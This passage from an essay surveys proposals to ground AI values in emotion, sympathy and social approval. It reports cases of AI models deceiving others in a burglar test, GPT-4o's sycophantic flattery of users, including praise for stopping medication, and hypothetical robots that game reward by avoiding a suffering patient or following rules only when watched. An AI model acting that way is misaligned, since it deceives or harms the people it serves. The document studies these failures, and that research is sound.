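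They also show that the rule in the street example is too simple. Under that rule, a stored value of −5 can change only after a new experience, but these rats changed their response without one. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* accounts for this by having the body's present state adjust a cue's value when the animal meets it. Milder shifts are common, and *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* gives the examples of food tasting better when we are hungry and warmth feeling better when we are cold. A complete reversal may be rare, however, and the dopamine researchers knew of no food other than salt that could switch from punishment to reward.

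Wanting and liking usually go together, but the neuroscientist Kent Berridge found that they depend on separate processes in the brain. Liking is the pleasure of having something and wanting is the pull towards it, and an intervention can suppress either one without the other. This is awkward for Sotala because he bases his definition on liking, while a value function is supposed to guide choices, which sounds more like wanting. He chose liking because wanting something without liking it looks like a compulsion, and he doubts that a machine should treat compulsions as values. He calls this a preliminary conjecture. The choice seems sensible, but it depends on a judgment about which parts of a person deserve respect, which experiments on rats can't settle.

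The most direct recent test is *Investigating the relationship between affective valence and reinforcement learning* (Parr, Madlon-Kay and colleagues, 2026). In the first study, 101 people chose repeatedly between pairs of abstract pictures, each of which won or lost them up to $5. They saw what both pictures paid and regularly rated how they felt. Their feelings depended on the money they won, how it compared with what they had expected, and how it compared with what the other picture would have paid. Across three tasks, people also tended to return to the pictures that had made them feel better, beyond the effect of the money.

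So affect does steer choice, as Sotala supposed, but it doesn't directly show how much a person values something. Winning $2 may delight somebody who expected to lose and annoy somebody who has just seen the other picture pay $5. A machine that used only their facial expressions would infer that they valued $2 differently. *Affect, Learning, and Choice* (Parr, 2026) reports initial evidence from conditioning experiments that a feeling represents the value of a thing relative to some point of comparison, which a value learner would also have to work out. These results, from choices over a few dollars, may not extend to concepts like home or freedom, which matter most to Sotala's proposal.

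Emotion might help an agent learn faster. In 2008 Robert Marinier and John Laird gave a reinforcement learning agent simple appraisals of how its task was going, and used the resulting feelings as its reward. It learned faster in a toy environment than a standard agent did. But the standard agent received feedback only when it reached its goal, while the emotional one received it throughout, so a plain score for getting closer to the goal might have worked just as well. The appraisals came from a larger model that Marinier, Laird and Lewis (2009), in *A computational unification of cognitive behavior and emotion*, built in Soar, a general-purpose architecture for simulating thought. Zhang, Broekens and Jokinen (2023), in *Modeling Cognitive-Affective Processes with Appraisal and Reinforcement Learning*, tie emotion more closely to learning by deriving three appraisals from the same kind of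 update as in the street example: whether an event matters to a goal, whether it helps, and how much power the agent has over it.

The idea has also reached people who build large AI systems. In *Ilya Sutskever* (November 2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, what in machine learning corresponds to emotion. Sutskever said it should be "some kind of a value function thing". He described a man whose brain damage had taken away his emotions. The man could still talk well and solve puzzles, but he needed hours to choose his socks and made terrible financial decisions. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* objects that the damage may also have harmed his thinking, and that he may have kept some emotion. Both points are fair, and Sutskever was recalling the case from memory. He was cautious about what it implied for AI, and thought a model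 might learn something equivalent from its training data. Language models do have emotion vectors, directions in their internal activity that correspond to emotion concepts, but a model that represents the concept of fear doesn't necessarily use it as a value function.

### What a value learner would do with the map

Suppose the care robot were a value learner of Sotala's kind. It would first learn what its patient finds rewarding, including food, freedom from pain, her emotional reactions and her moral intuitions. Then it would map her concepts and the feelings she attaches to them. "Managing on my own" might feel warm, "hospital" full of dread, and "the noon pill" faintly disgusting. With this map it could rank the options much as she would. To judge something new to her, such as a move to another flat, it would simulate her life there, estimate how much reward she would get from it, and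 predict how she would come to feel about the place.

That last step has the same flaw as Hibbard's first design, since it would favour altering her brain. Sotala's remedy, like Hibbard's second design, has the robot judge its own actions by her existing values. However, a robot that applied this check to everything could not arrange a move that she dreads now but would soon be glad of.

Her values will also conflict with one another. Sotala discusses this using the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's *social intuitionist model*, which holds that moral judgements usually come from quick intuitions and that people construct their reasons afterwards. Haidt's best-known example is a story about an adult brother and sister who sleep together once, use two kinds of contraception, keep it secret and feel closer as a result. Most people immediately say that this was wrong, and many then mention birth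 defects until someone reminds them of the contraception. Sotala attributes the judgement to the strong negative affect that the concept of incest carries. Later experiments by Edward Royzman and colleagues suggest that many people doubt the siblings ran no risk, in which case their reasons are better than Haidt thought.

The model is social because other people shape the intuitions. Haidt suggests that children lose intuitions their culture neglects, much as they lose the ability to hear sounds their language doesn't use. Customs also shape intuitions. Temples in Orissa, India, have zones of increasing purity, and a child who grows up with rules about who may enter each zone may later find the idea of sacredness obvious.

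Haidt leaves room for reasoning when intuitions clash. Abortion may feel wrong to someone when she thinks about the fetus and right when she thinks about the woman. She goes back and forth until one side feels right. A value learner could simulate this process to predict what a person would conclude. It could also draw her attention to cases she hadn't considered, since it can consider more intuitions at once than she can.

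The values she ends up with may depend on the order in which she considers the questions, because an intuition she overrules on one question may carry less weight on the next. Sotala suggests that if a person's values could develop in several directions, the machine might nudge her towards the ones that are easiest to satisfy, provided that her current values endorse the nudging. She may refuse, and on his account the machine must accept that. But each nudge changes the values she uses to judge the next one, and a machine that benefits when her values are easy to satisfy has a reason to take many small steps.

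Sotala lists several weaknesses in his framework. It would not have predicted that less emotional people tend to give more utilitarian answers to moral dilemmas (answers that aim at the best total outcome). In 2016 it was also too vague to make new predictions. Sotala criticises preferences for failing to capture the drug addict's conflict, but he only partly explains it. Negative affect around "being a drug user" explains why the addict wants to stop, but not why the addict takes the drug anyway.

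### Starting from what mammals share

A machine that set out to learn human values knowing nothing about people would need many observations and might do harm while collecting them. Sarma and Hay (2016), in *Mammalian Value Systems*, want to give it a better first guess. They divide human values into three parts: values shared with other mammals, human cognition, and several thousand years of social and cultural history. The machine would need only the mammalian part at the start and could learn much of the rest from books, films and the news.

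The mammalian part relies on the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp and his co-author Lucy Biven, who describe seven emotional systems: seeking (which drives exploration), rage, fear, lust, care for offspring and loved ones, panic or grief at separation, and play. All seven depend largely on old structures beneath the cortex, which vary less between species than the cortex does. *Integrative Biological Simulation, Neuropsychology, and AI Safety* (2018), a follow-up, suggests that some of this may also apply to other vertebrates.

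Sarma and Hay imagine a household robot that correctly infers that the family cat is nutritious, but not that the family loves it. A robot that expected humans to have a care system would have some reason to suspect this before acting. They also hope that shared foundations will make conflicts easier to resolve. If one friend wants Indian food and the other wants Italian, it may turn out that one likes spice and the other likes noodles, and both will be happy with Thai. But some conflicts come from the shared systems themselves, as when two people want the same piece of land and no alternative would satisfy both.

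A more serious difficulty is that Sarma and Hay seem to want to use the seven systems in two ways. Mostly they treat the systems as a first guess about what humans value, and knowing that people feel rage is useful for that. Elsewhere they write about an AI with a mammalian goal structure at its core, but nobody should want a powerful machine that itself feels rage. The first use is much safer, though the designer would still have to make the machine care about the values it had guessed.

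Panksepp's list is also in dispute. Lisa Feldman Barrett, among others, argues that the brain has no dedicated circuit for each emotion. Sarma and Hay acknowledge competing theories and propose testing their own hypothesis by inferring goals from large collections of videos of people and other mammals, then comparing the results.

Their proposal and Sotala's would fit together fairly well. The seven systems are the same for everyone, while the affect attached to a person's concepts depends on her own life. From the seven systems, the care robot could guess that its patient will suffer if it keeps her from the people she loves, but it would have to learn from her who those people are.

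## Building sympathy into an agent's reward

A care robot could identify whom its patient loves and what she fears and still have no reason to treat her well. Psychologists distinguish *cognitive empathy*, which is knowing what another person feels without being moved by it, from *affective empathy*, in which the other person's feelings change one's own state. According to *Brain-Inspired Affective Empathy Computational Model and Its Application on Altruistic Rescue Task*, affective empathy is more basic because it appears early in life and exists in animals such as rodents and birds. Several researchers want to build affective empathy into machines by making part of a machine's reward depend on how somebody else is doing.

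### Robots with something to lose

Some of these proposals begin with the robot's body. Stenseke's punching robot could learn only from damage to itself. Balkenius, Cañamero and colleagues (2016), in *Outline of a Sensory-Motor Perspective on Intrinsically Moral Agents*, describe a robot that could learn more by watching other people. It would need seven competences:

1. **A body with needs.** The robot has to keep internal variables such as energy within range, so some things are good or bad for it.
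2. **Development.** It takes on values gradually from the people around it, much as a child does.
3. **Social emotions.** It reads people's expressions and has simple counterparts of hope, fear, relief and frustration.
4. **Observational learning.** It learns from what happens between other people.
5. **Causal perception.** It can see who did what to whom.
6. **Learning consequences.** It remembers what each action leads to, so it can start from an outcome it wants and find an action that produces it.
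7. **Understanding goals.** It works back from someone's movements to what they are trying to do, which tells it what would help them.

Suppose this robot sees one man hit another. It hears the victim cry out, treats the cry as a bad event and lowers the value it has stored for hitting, as if it had thrown the punch itself. It learns that hitting is bad without ever having been hit. It also sees who threw the punch and comes to expect him to hit again. Next time it may step in.

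The robot's hope and relief count as positive, and its fear and frustration as negative. After an event, its overall feeling is the value of what happened minus the value of what it expected. If it expects a laugh worth 5 and gets a shrug worth 1, its overall feeling is −4. Balkenius and colleagues point out that this calculation is close to the update rule of reinforcement learning, so the feelings can guide what the robot does next.

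They outlined this robot but didn't build it, and they acknowledge its limits. It would struggle to learn why flying a flag upside down offends people, because the harm is symbolic. It would also pick up the morals of whoever raised it. They cite a classic experiment in which young children who had watched an adult attack a doll were more likely to attack it themselves. A doll doesn't cry out, so the robot would have no sign of pain to learn from, and the same is true of victims who hide their pain.

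The bigger gap is in explaining why the cry counts as a bad event, since it is only a sound until something makes it unpleasant to the robot. Balkenius and colleagues say an empathetic robot would mirror other people's reactions in its own emotional system, but a robot can have a body and needs without this mirroring, so a designer has to add it.

The neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio emphasize the body even more in *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019). They observe that engineers often define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals without saying whose goals. They think a machine should have its own goal of staying intact, as living things do. They would build robots out of soft materials full of sensors, so that a cut in the skin would be a real threat to the robot, which could detect and repair the damage.

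A robot that values its own survival might protect itself at people's expense. Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level* reports that Man and Damasio's answer is to give the robot two rules, to feel good and to feel empathy. They want an "obligatory link" between the robot's feelings and those of others. But they also hope robots will discover their basic values themselves instead of getting them from a designer, and it is hard to see how a robot would discover an obligatory link.

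Christov-Moore, Reggente and colleagues (2023) argue that research on artificial empathy has neglected affect and so encourages sociopathic behaviour. Crable's *Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?* quotes Damasio as saying that an empathic AI must behave "as if harm and benefit to others are occurring to itself". Crable describes a software version in which a program treats the balance of certain internal variables as its health. Bad actions upset that balance and good ones restore it. Somebody would still have to decide which actions upset the balance, so this looks like an ordinary reward function described in medical terms.

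### Tying one agent's needs to another's

Man later tested the obligatory link in simulation. Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, took their cue from capuchin monkeys, which will share food through a mesh with a neighbour who has none. Their simulated agents have a *drive*, D, which measures how far an agent's body is from the state it should be in. The reward at each step is the fall in drive,

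r = β(Dₜ − Dₜ₊₁),

where β is a constant that sets the scale. An agent gains by meeting a need and loses when a need grows. To add affective empathy, Yoshida and Man include the partner's drive in the agent's own:

D = D(self) + w × D(partner), with w = 0.5.

They compared four kinds of agent. The first had no empathy. The second had cognitive empathy, so it could observe its partner's energy, but its drive did not include the partner's. The third had affective empathy, so its drive included the partner's, but it could not observe the partner's energy. The fourth had both, which they call full empathy.

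In the simplest task, one agent, the possessor, has food and chooses at each step whether to eat it or pass it to the partner. Energy is either High or Low. An agent that gets no food drops from High to Low with probability 0.1 and then stays there until it is fed. Drive is about 0.05 when energy is High and 3.00 when it is Low. Suppose the possessor is High and its partner is Low:

| | Possessor eats | Possessor passes |
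|---|---|---|
| Possessor's own expected drive | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| Partner's drive | 3.00 | 0.05 |
| Total with no coupling | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| Total with w = 0.5 | 1.55 | 0.37 |

The 0.35 comes from a 90% chance of staying at 0.05 and a 10% chance of going to 3.00. Lower totals are better, so an uncoupled possessor eats and a coupled one shares. In this one-step calculation, passing gives the lower total whenever w exceeds 0.1. The real agents look further ahead, so their threshold may differ.

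If both agents are Low, the same sum at w = 0.5 favours eating, by 1.55 to 3.02, so the possessor would feed itself first. It would put its partner first only if w were above 1. This rule is sensible for two hungry monkeys but less attractive in a care robot, which might go off to recharge while its patient lay on the floor.

The simulations matched the calculation. Possessors with no empathy rarely passed food, and their partners soon starved. Those with cognitive empathy did no better, even though they could see their partners starving. With affective or full empathy, both agents survived for a long time. The affective possessor couldn't detect when its partner was hungry, so it passed food very often to be safe. The full-empathy possessor was more likely to pass food when its partner needed it.

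Yoshida and Man's second task is harder. The partner is stuck at one end of a row of five squares and the food is at the other, so the possessor has to fetch the food and carry it across. Energy is now a continuous number with an ideal value of 0, and the drive is its square. With β = 100, an agent gains about 8.8 points from a meal when its energy is −0.5, but only about 1 point at −0.1. At 0 it loses about 0.9 points, because the meal pushes its energy above the ideal value.

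The third task puts two agents in an open field where both can gather food. An agent whose energy falls below −0.7 can't move until the other feeds it, and an accident can leave either agent in this state. Coupled agents learned to fetch food for a stranded partner, but uncoupled ones didn't, even though each might later need the other's help. This is slight evidence against Cruz's view that mutual dependence will make machines moral, though a better learner might have discovered that a living partner is useful.

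### Reading the partner's face

So far, the possessor or its reward function had received the partner's energy level directly. Real animals have to judge another animal's state from the outside, so Yoshida and Man gave each agent an expression, a set of five numbers that depended on its energy. Both agents expressed a given energy level in the same way. The possessor learned a *decoder* by comparing its own expressions with its own energy, then used it to estimate its partner's energy from its partner's expressions. Adam Smith thought human sympathy worked in a similar way.

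They ran each version 20 times in the row of squares. The figures below are the average number of steps both agents survived, with 95% confidence intervals:

| Possessor | Trained decoder | Untrained decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive empathy | 356 ± 29 | 368 ± 31 |
| Affective empathy | 2,147 ± 558 | 1,628 ± 795 |
| Full empathy | 2,625 ± 499 | 1,125 ± 802 |

A partner that started at 0 and never ate would last about 333 steps, so the possessors with cognitive empathy were barely helping their partners.

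Surprisingly, the last column shows that possessors whose reward depended on an untrained decoder's output kept their partners alive for much longer than those with cognitive empathy did, even though such a decoder turns the partner's expression into a more or less arbitrary number. This didn't happen in the simpler food-sharing task, and Yoshida and Man suspect that it has to do with energy being continuous. Perhaps even an arbitrary number rises and falls with the partner's energy, so that in some runs the possessor could improve it only by feeding the partner. The wide intervals would fit some runs working and others failing. If so, a machine can appear to care for a partner whose state it badly misreads, and a designer who saw only the successful runs wouldn't notice the misreading.

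The decoder works because the two agents have identical bodies and expressions. A care robot doesn't wince or turn pale, so it couldn't learn what these signs mean from its own case. Its designers would again face the symbol grounding problem of linking what the robot has learned about faces to what its patient feels.

They would also have to supply the sympathy. Yoshida and Man added the coupling by hand, and once an agent's reward includes its partner's welfare, the agent unsurprisingly helps. In an earlier version, *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (Yoshida and Man, 2024), they call the coupling term "hypothetical" and conclude that agents need some motive beyond their own homeostasis. The experiments are more informative about what doesn't produce helping, since neither having needs nor knowing about another agent's needs was enough.

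### Sympathy Reward and its opposite

Human sympathy is far more complex than a coupling of 0.5 towards everyone. Byrnes, in *Social drives 1* (2025), proposes that a circuit in the hypothalamus and brainstem produces what he calls *Sympathy Reward*, which is pleasure when a friend or someone we admire seems to feel good, and displeasure when they seem to feel bad. When the other person's feeling is about us, he calls the result *Approval Reward*. The circuit is a hypothesis meant to explain familiar behaviour.

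In Byrnes's account, the strength of sympathy depends on how important the other person seems, and its sign depends on whether they seem to be a friend or an enemy. In Yoshida and Man's terms, w would differ from person to person. A stranger who seemed unimportant might get 0.05, which is too low in the one-step sum for the possessor to share its food. An enemy would get a negative w. At −0.5, eating gives a total of −1.45 and passing gives 0.32, so the possessor does best by letting its partner go hungry. Byrnes calls this *Schadenfreude Reward*.

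He would leave out of an AI the rewards aimed at enemies. That seems right, although the robot Balkenius and colleagues describe is supposed to feel something like anger when it sees one person hit another. That robot would have to be able to stop an attacker without wanting him to suffer.

People also feel sympathy at a distance, such as when a friend in another city is ill. Byrnes uses fear of spiders to explain why the brain needs a special mechanism for this. Suppose genes can build a detector for large spiders in view, but not for the belief that a spider is nearby. If only the detector triggered the unpleasant signal, a person could stop it by closing their eyes, and would gradually learn not to worry about unseen spiders. Byrnes therefore thinks that thoughts resembling the sight of a spider also trigger the signal. An AI would need a similar mechanism to keep caring about people it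 can't currently perceive.

### Caring about the wrong beings

The *moral circle* is the set of beings whose welfare an agent takes into account. Byrnes lists five ways that sympathy can leave out beings who belong in this circle. The agent may not think about the other person. It may think about them without seeing them as a person, for instance by attending to a deformity instead of the face. It may see them as an enemy, or as unimportant. Or it may believe they are doing well when they aren't. A care robot that relied on facial expressions could easily make the last mistake with a patient who has Parkinson's disease, which can leave the face almost still.

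People sometimes make these mistakes because sympathy makes other people's suffering unpleasant, which gives them a motive not to notice it. They can look away, or persuade themselves that the sufferer is fine or deserved it. If the care robot loses 4 points whenever it notices that its patient is upset, it can protect its score by staying out of her room. Byrnes is more puzzled that people ever pay attention to a suffering friend. He suggests that they like to think of themselves as compassionate, that anxiety holds their attention, and that people enjoy thinking about other people anyway. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he proposes making attention to people rewarding in itself for an AI, which would offset some of the temptation to look away.

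Sympathy can also extend too far. People feel sorry for teddy bears, and an AI that did the same might spend resources on them that could have helped somebody. Byrnes's real-life example is Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who tried to help the company's language model LaMDA. Whether that was a mistake depends on whether LaMDA could feel anything.

For a brain-like AI, Byrnes would use ordinary machine learning to recognise human faces and voices and attach the sympathy to those. He leans towards tuning the AI to care about people rather than animals. Animals would then do well to the extent that people want them to, and he thinks people mostly do want this when it requires no sacrifice. But kindness to animals often does require sacrifice, such as paying more for meat from well-treated animals, so an AI built this way would probably treat animals about as badly as people do now.

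### Happiness against people's wishes

An agent that cares about the right beings can still want the wrong thing for them, because Sympathy Reward depends on how people feel, not on what they want. The care robot that crushed a pill into its patient's yoghurt would earn even more of this reward if the pill made her cheerful. Byrnes gives similar examples, such as slipping antidepressants into unhappy people's drinks, giving them lobotomies, or putting them into an "experience machine", a hypothetical device that creates the illusion of a wonderful life. He thinks sympathy pushes people slightly towards all of these, but that other motives, especially Approval Reward, usually outweigh it.

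Byrnes imagines that a very powerful AI with only Sympathy Reward might strap everyone to tables on heroin drips, or replace humanity with whatever material holds the most pleasure. This is much the same failure as in Hibbard's first design.

Byrnes considers making sympathy weaker. If it is extremely strong, the AI maximises pleasure whatever the consequences, and if it is extremely weak, it has no effect. He suggests that a strength in between should do some good without overwhelming everything else, but admits that this argument isn't conclusive and that nobody knows the right strength. The right strength may also change with the AI's abilities. A modest push towards making people happy may be harmless in a robot that can only fetch slippers, but not in one that can rewrite brains.

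Yoshida and Man's homeostatic reward has an advantage here, because once the partner reaches the ideal state of zero drive, the agent gains nothing by trying to improve that state further. An AI rewarded for meeting people's needs would have less reason to fill the universe with ecstasy than one rewarded for making them as happy as possible. But it might still keep people sedated if that were the most reliable way to stop them from needing anything.

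Sympathy also makes an agent easy to exploit. Byrnes notes that if someone cares about your feelings, you have a reason to have feelings strategically, or to fake them. Unlike the simulated capuchins, which couldn't lie about being hungry, people can pretend to be upset. An agent too eager to help the person in front of it may also harm someone else, or leave the same person worse off later.

### Making a language model treat others as itself

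Researchers at the company AE Studio have applied another idea from the study of empathy to language models. Some neuroscientists think people empathise partly because their brains represent other people's experiences in much the same way as their own. In *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024) trained language models to represent themselves and others more similarly, hoping this would make the models less likely to deceive others.

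Their method uses pairs of prompts. In one, the model has the goal of stealing an object and has to suggest a room to itself. The other is the same except that Bob has the goal and the model suggests a room to him. The researchers measure the model's internal activity on both prompts and adjust the model to reduce the difference. They don't tell it to be honest or show it any honest answers.

For the test, the model reads that it is in a house with a burglar called Bob. One room holds a cheap object and another holds an expensive one, which both of them want to steal. Bob asks which room has the expensive object. The researchers count it as deception if the model points him to the room with the cheap one.

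| Model | Deceptive answers before training | After a plain request to be honest | After overlap training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 73.6% | 73.2% | 17.3% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 100% | 100% | 9.4% |
| CalmeRys-78B | 100% | 100% | 2.7% |

After the training, the two larger models lost about half a point or less on a ten-point test of general ability, and the smallest lost nothing. All three could still usually say where Bob would think an object was when he had seen it somewhere else, so they hadn't simply confused themselves with him. In the two larger models, the effect also carried over to a story about a treasure hunt, where it eliminated deception. The smallest model still gave deceptive answers to that story almost 100% of the time.

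These effects are large, but it isn't clear that empathy explains them. Like the test, the training prompts were about stealing things and recommending rooms. A model could therefore do well by learning to name the room with the valuable object whenever anyone asks, which has little to do with how it represents other people. In an online exchange with critics, Vaiana accepted that the model's self-directed, honest pattern comes to dominate and said this was more or less what the researchers wanted. The paper does show that the method can remove deception under its own test conditions, which Vaiana said was all the researchers set out to establish.

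Even if overlap is responsible, it isn't affective empathy, because the model is no worse off when Bob loses out. Byrnes's point about the spider suggests that the effect of resemblance alone fades when the reward doesn't support it, so later training that happened to reward deception could undo the effect. Honesty also isn't enough to make an agent good. Most people wouldn't call a burglar's accomplice good because she honestly tells him where the valuables are.

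### Hinton's maternal instincts

The best-known call for sympathetic machines comes from Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks. At the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, he proposed giving AI systems "maternal instincts". He doubts that people can stay in charge of machines more intelligent than they are, and the Greek news site Madata.GR (2026) reports that he estimates a 10 to 20% chance that AI wipes out humanity. He argued that the only good example of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one is a baby controlling its mother, which works because she can't bear to hear it cry.

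Hinton described a goal but had no method for reaching it, and he still thinks the goal is a long way off. In September 2026, he said that present systems mainly pursue whatever goal people give them, rather than people's well-being (Ma, 2026, *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*).

Other researchers quickly responded to Hinton's idea. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, thought it framed the problem the wrong way and wanted AI that preserves human dignity and agency. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, called it a simplified version of his own idea, which was to hardwire AI systems to pursue only the objectives people give them, within built-in limits that include empathy and submission to humans. When Hinton repeated his call in New York in 2026, the Taiwanese site TechNews (2026) reported a dispute with cognitive scientists over whether AI is a new kind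 of being or merely a tool for prediction. The simulated possessors were very simple programs, yet they shared their food once their reward included the partner's needs, which shows that sympathy can change a machine's behavior even if the machine isn't a new kind of being.

Li's objection seems the stronger one. Mothers constantly and rightly overrule their babies because a baby can't judge what is good for it, but the woman who refuses her noon pill can make that judgement. A robot that felt towards her as a mother does would probably insist that she take the pill, whereas the nursing-home residents in Zhong and Schmiedel's study put autonomy first. Mothers also tend to favour their own children over other people's, so a maternal AI would have to regard everyone as its child to treat people equally.

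In October 2026, Hinton questioned whether such a drive would last in systems that can rewrite their own code, according to EconoTimes' *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People*. The year before, he had suggested that it would, because an AI that cared about people wouldn't want to lose the instinct that kept them safe. Similarly, a mother who could take a pill to stop loving her child would presumably refuse it, for the child's sake. But this argument assumes that the AI knows what each change to its code will do, and programmers are often wrong about the effects of such changes.

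### Whether such machines would suffer

If Man and Damasio's robots really had feelings, some of those feelings would be bad. A robot with a cut in its skin might be in pain, and sympathy would add other people's troubles to its own. Under Yoshida and Man's equation, a robot caring for a dying patient has a large drive that it can do nothing to reduce, and a company might make millions of such robots.

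The philosopher Thomas Metzinger has called for a moratorium until 2050 on research that could create conscious machines, because they might suffer. Balkenius and colleagues, by contrast, expect that people may come to treat moral robots as *moral patients*, beings whose welfare matters for its own sake. They count this as a benefit because it would make real social relations with robots possible. But a care home would then have duties to its robots, which might conflict with its duties to its residents.

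One answer to Metzinger is that a drive need not be a feeling. In Yoshida and Man's first task, an agent's whole body is a single variable with two values, and hardly anyone would say that the agent suffers when the variable is Low. Misselhorn's idea of desires without conscious feeling would extend this answer to more complicated machines. But Man and Damasio can give it less easily, because they want machines with real equivalents of feeling.

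Another possibility is consciousness without suffering. *Artificial consciousness* describes suggestions by Metzinger himself and by Agarwal and Edelman that a machine might have experiences like the meditative states of the Buddhist tradition. It isn't clear that such a machine would be motivated to help anyone. But in a task that never ends, the motive to help doesn't require negative rewards, because adding the same amount to every reward doesn't change which action is best. An agent whose rewards run from −10 to 0 will make the same choices as one whose rewards run from 0 to 10, though we don't know whether the second agent would feel any better.

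Some people would prefer robots that understand pain without feeling it. In a survey described in *Human preferences for cognitive and emotional capabilities in robots*, seven responses (8.3%) asked for a robot with empathy and understanding but no feelings of its own. Yoshida and Man's cognitive possessors had only understanding, and their partners starved.

A designer could get closer to what these respondents want by keeping the partner's drive in the reward and dropping the robot's own. Sympathy in this sense requires the robot to estimate how its patient is doing, which it can do without being hungry or afraid of damage. The robot would still lose points when its patient suffered, so if losing points feels bad, the objection remains. But it wouldn't suffer from unmet needs of its own, and it would put charging its battery ahead of helping her only so that it could help her later. It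 would, however, have to learn to read her feelings without having any of its own to compare them with.

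## Learning from approval and disapproval

The care robot's patient scolds it when it insists on the noon pill and thanks it when it backs down. A designer could use these reactions as a training signal, so that thanks raise the robot's score and a scolding lowers it. Or the designer could try to give the robot a wish to be well thought of, which would affect its behavior even while the patient was asleep.

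The two approaches could produce quite different robots. Byrnes imagines a trainer who secretly presses a reward button whenever a robot follows a rule. He expects the robot to learn to want to be seen following rules, and to break them when it could get away with it. Most people, by contrast, leave a tip in a restaurant they will never visit again, and would feel a little ashamed if they didn't.

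### Social acceptability in place of ethical theory

In *What if*, Rolf and Crook consider a household robot whose owner asks it to fetch cash from the bank. At home the robot picks up whatever its owner wants, so it may have no concept of property. If the cash machine doesn't work, it might see nothing wrong with stealing the money. It might also cause trouble on its own initiative, for example by killing the neighbours' dog because its barking annoys the owner.

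Rolf and Crook doubt that designers can prevent this with rules, because they cannwrite rules for situations they have not foreseen, and a longer list is harder to keep consistent. They would instead give the robot a value function that combines egocentric motives, such as pain, pleasure and keeping itself running, with social motives (empathy, obedience and a need for acceptance), which the people around it shape. A robot with nothing to do would predict which situation it would value most and adopt that as its goal. For example, it might predict that its owner would be grateful for a cake, and bake one. It would evaluate orders in the same way, so obedience would count in favour of fetching the cash and expected disapproval would count against stealing it.

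Rolf and Crook, with the roboticist Jochen Steil, turned this into a research plan in *From Social Interaction to Ethical AI* (2018). They complained that participants in the public debate expect machines to solve dilemmas that people can't agree on. They proposed asking whether a machine's behaviour is socially acceptable instead of whether it is ideally ethical. Over time, the machine would learn what is acceptable from social rewards, as a child does. The plan lists experiments but does not report a finished robot.

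For much of a care robot's work, this seems a sensible target. A patient's reaction is the best evidence of whether the robot intruded by coming in while she was dressing, though it can't show whether Kant's moral theory is correct. Rare and serious acts are harder because the disapproval comes only after the harm, as with the neighbours' reaction to a dead dog, so the robot has to predict it from milder cases. The designer must also decide whose reactions count. Caregivers and medical staff disagreed about the bathroom camera in Kim's study, so a robot would learn different norms depending on which group trained it.

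### Punishing, telling and hinting

Disapproval ranges from a cold look to an arrest. Tzeng, Ajmeri and Singh (2024), in *Norm Enforcement with a Soft Touch*, compared several kinds in a simulated epidemic. Each society had 100 agents, 30 of them infected at the start, who moved between home, a park, a café and a vaccination clinic. The agents learned by reinforcement which actions raised their scores. They lost 2 points for dying and 1 point for a forced quarantine. They gained 1 point for achieving their current goal, such as shopping or hiking, and lost 1 point for failing to achieve it.

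In one society nobody reacted to anyone's behaviour. In the other four, healthy agents could force visibly ill agents they met in public to go home. Three of these societies replaced some of the forced quarantines with something milder:

- **Tell:** agents warned the offender about the punishment, and the offender treated the warning as worth half a punishment.
- **Emote:** agents showed their feelings, and offenders could feel guilty.
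- **Hint:** agents showed their attitude, and the offender could both feel guilty and infer a warning, worth 30% of a punishment.

To make the comparison fair, Tzeng and colleagues set the total chance of a reaction at 38% in all four. These are the averages over 20 runs, once each society had settled down:

| Society | Healthy | Dead | Vaccinated | Infected agents staying home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
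| No reactions | 46.3% | 41.0% | 82.4% | 61% |
| Quarantine only | 77.6% | 19.8% | 36.7% | 96% |
| Quarantine and telling | 76.3% | 20.8% | 35.3% | 95% |
| Quarantine and emotion | 67.1% | 29.1% | 32.7% | 95% |
| Quarantine and hints | 97.5% | 2.1% | 93.6% | 99% |

Agents in the hint society also achieved their goals most often. It was the only society where nearly everybody got vaccinated and nearly everybody who was ill stayed home, which probably explains why so few died. Nobody had programmed in a vaccination norm. Tzeng and colleagues say the agents learned it because getting vaccinated benefited them.

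It is less clear that the softness of the hints was responsible. A hint gave the offender both guilt and a warning. Telling gave only a warning and emotion gave only guilt, and neither did better than quarantine alone. No society combined guilt with explicit warnings, so the advantage may come from having both. The vaccination figures are also odd, since three of the societies with enforcement had less than half the rate of the society with none. The rule banned ill agents from the clinic as well as the café, which may have taught agents to avoid the clinic, but the hint society had the same ban.

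Tzeng and colleagues assumed that all communication was honest and that everyone understood it. Their agents could still blame the wrong person, because a healthy agent looked ill to others 20% of the time, as someone might when pepper makes their eyes water. In real life, people can also fake disapproval to get their way.

Later simulations have used language models in place of simple learners. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2025), Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli had pairs of models pick a name from a list and rewarded them for picking the same one. Whole populations settled on a shared name without any central instruction. They could develop a collective preference for certain names even when the individual models had none, and a small group that kept using a different name could switch the whole population to it. The choice of name hardly matters,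 but a committed minority might be able to push a harmful norm in the same way.

### What users' approval did to GPT-4o

The largest test of approval as a training signal has involved real people. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, that made the model noticeably sycophantic, telling people what they wanted to hear. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. The BBC reported that one user said it had praised them for stopping their medication. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

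In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (May 2025), OpenAI explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Routine evaluations had looked good, and users in a trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide whether to release a model measured sycophancy, and the company released the update.

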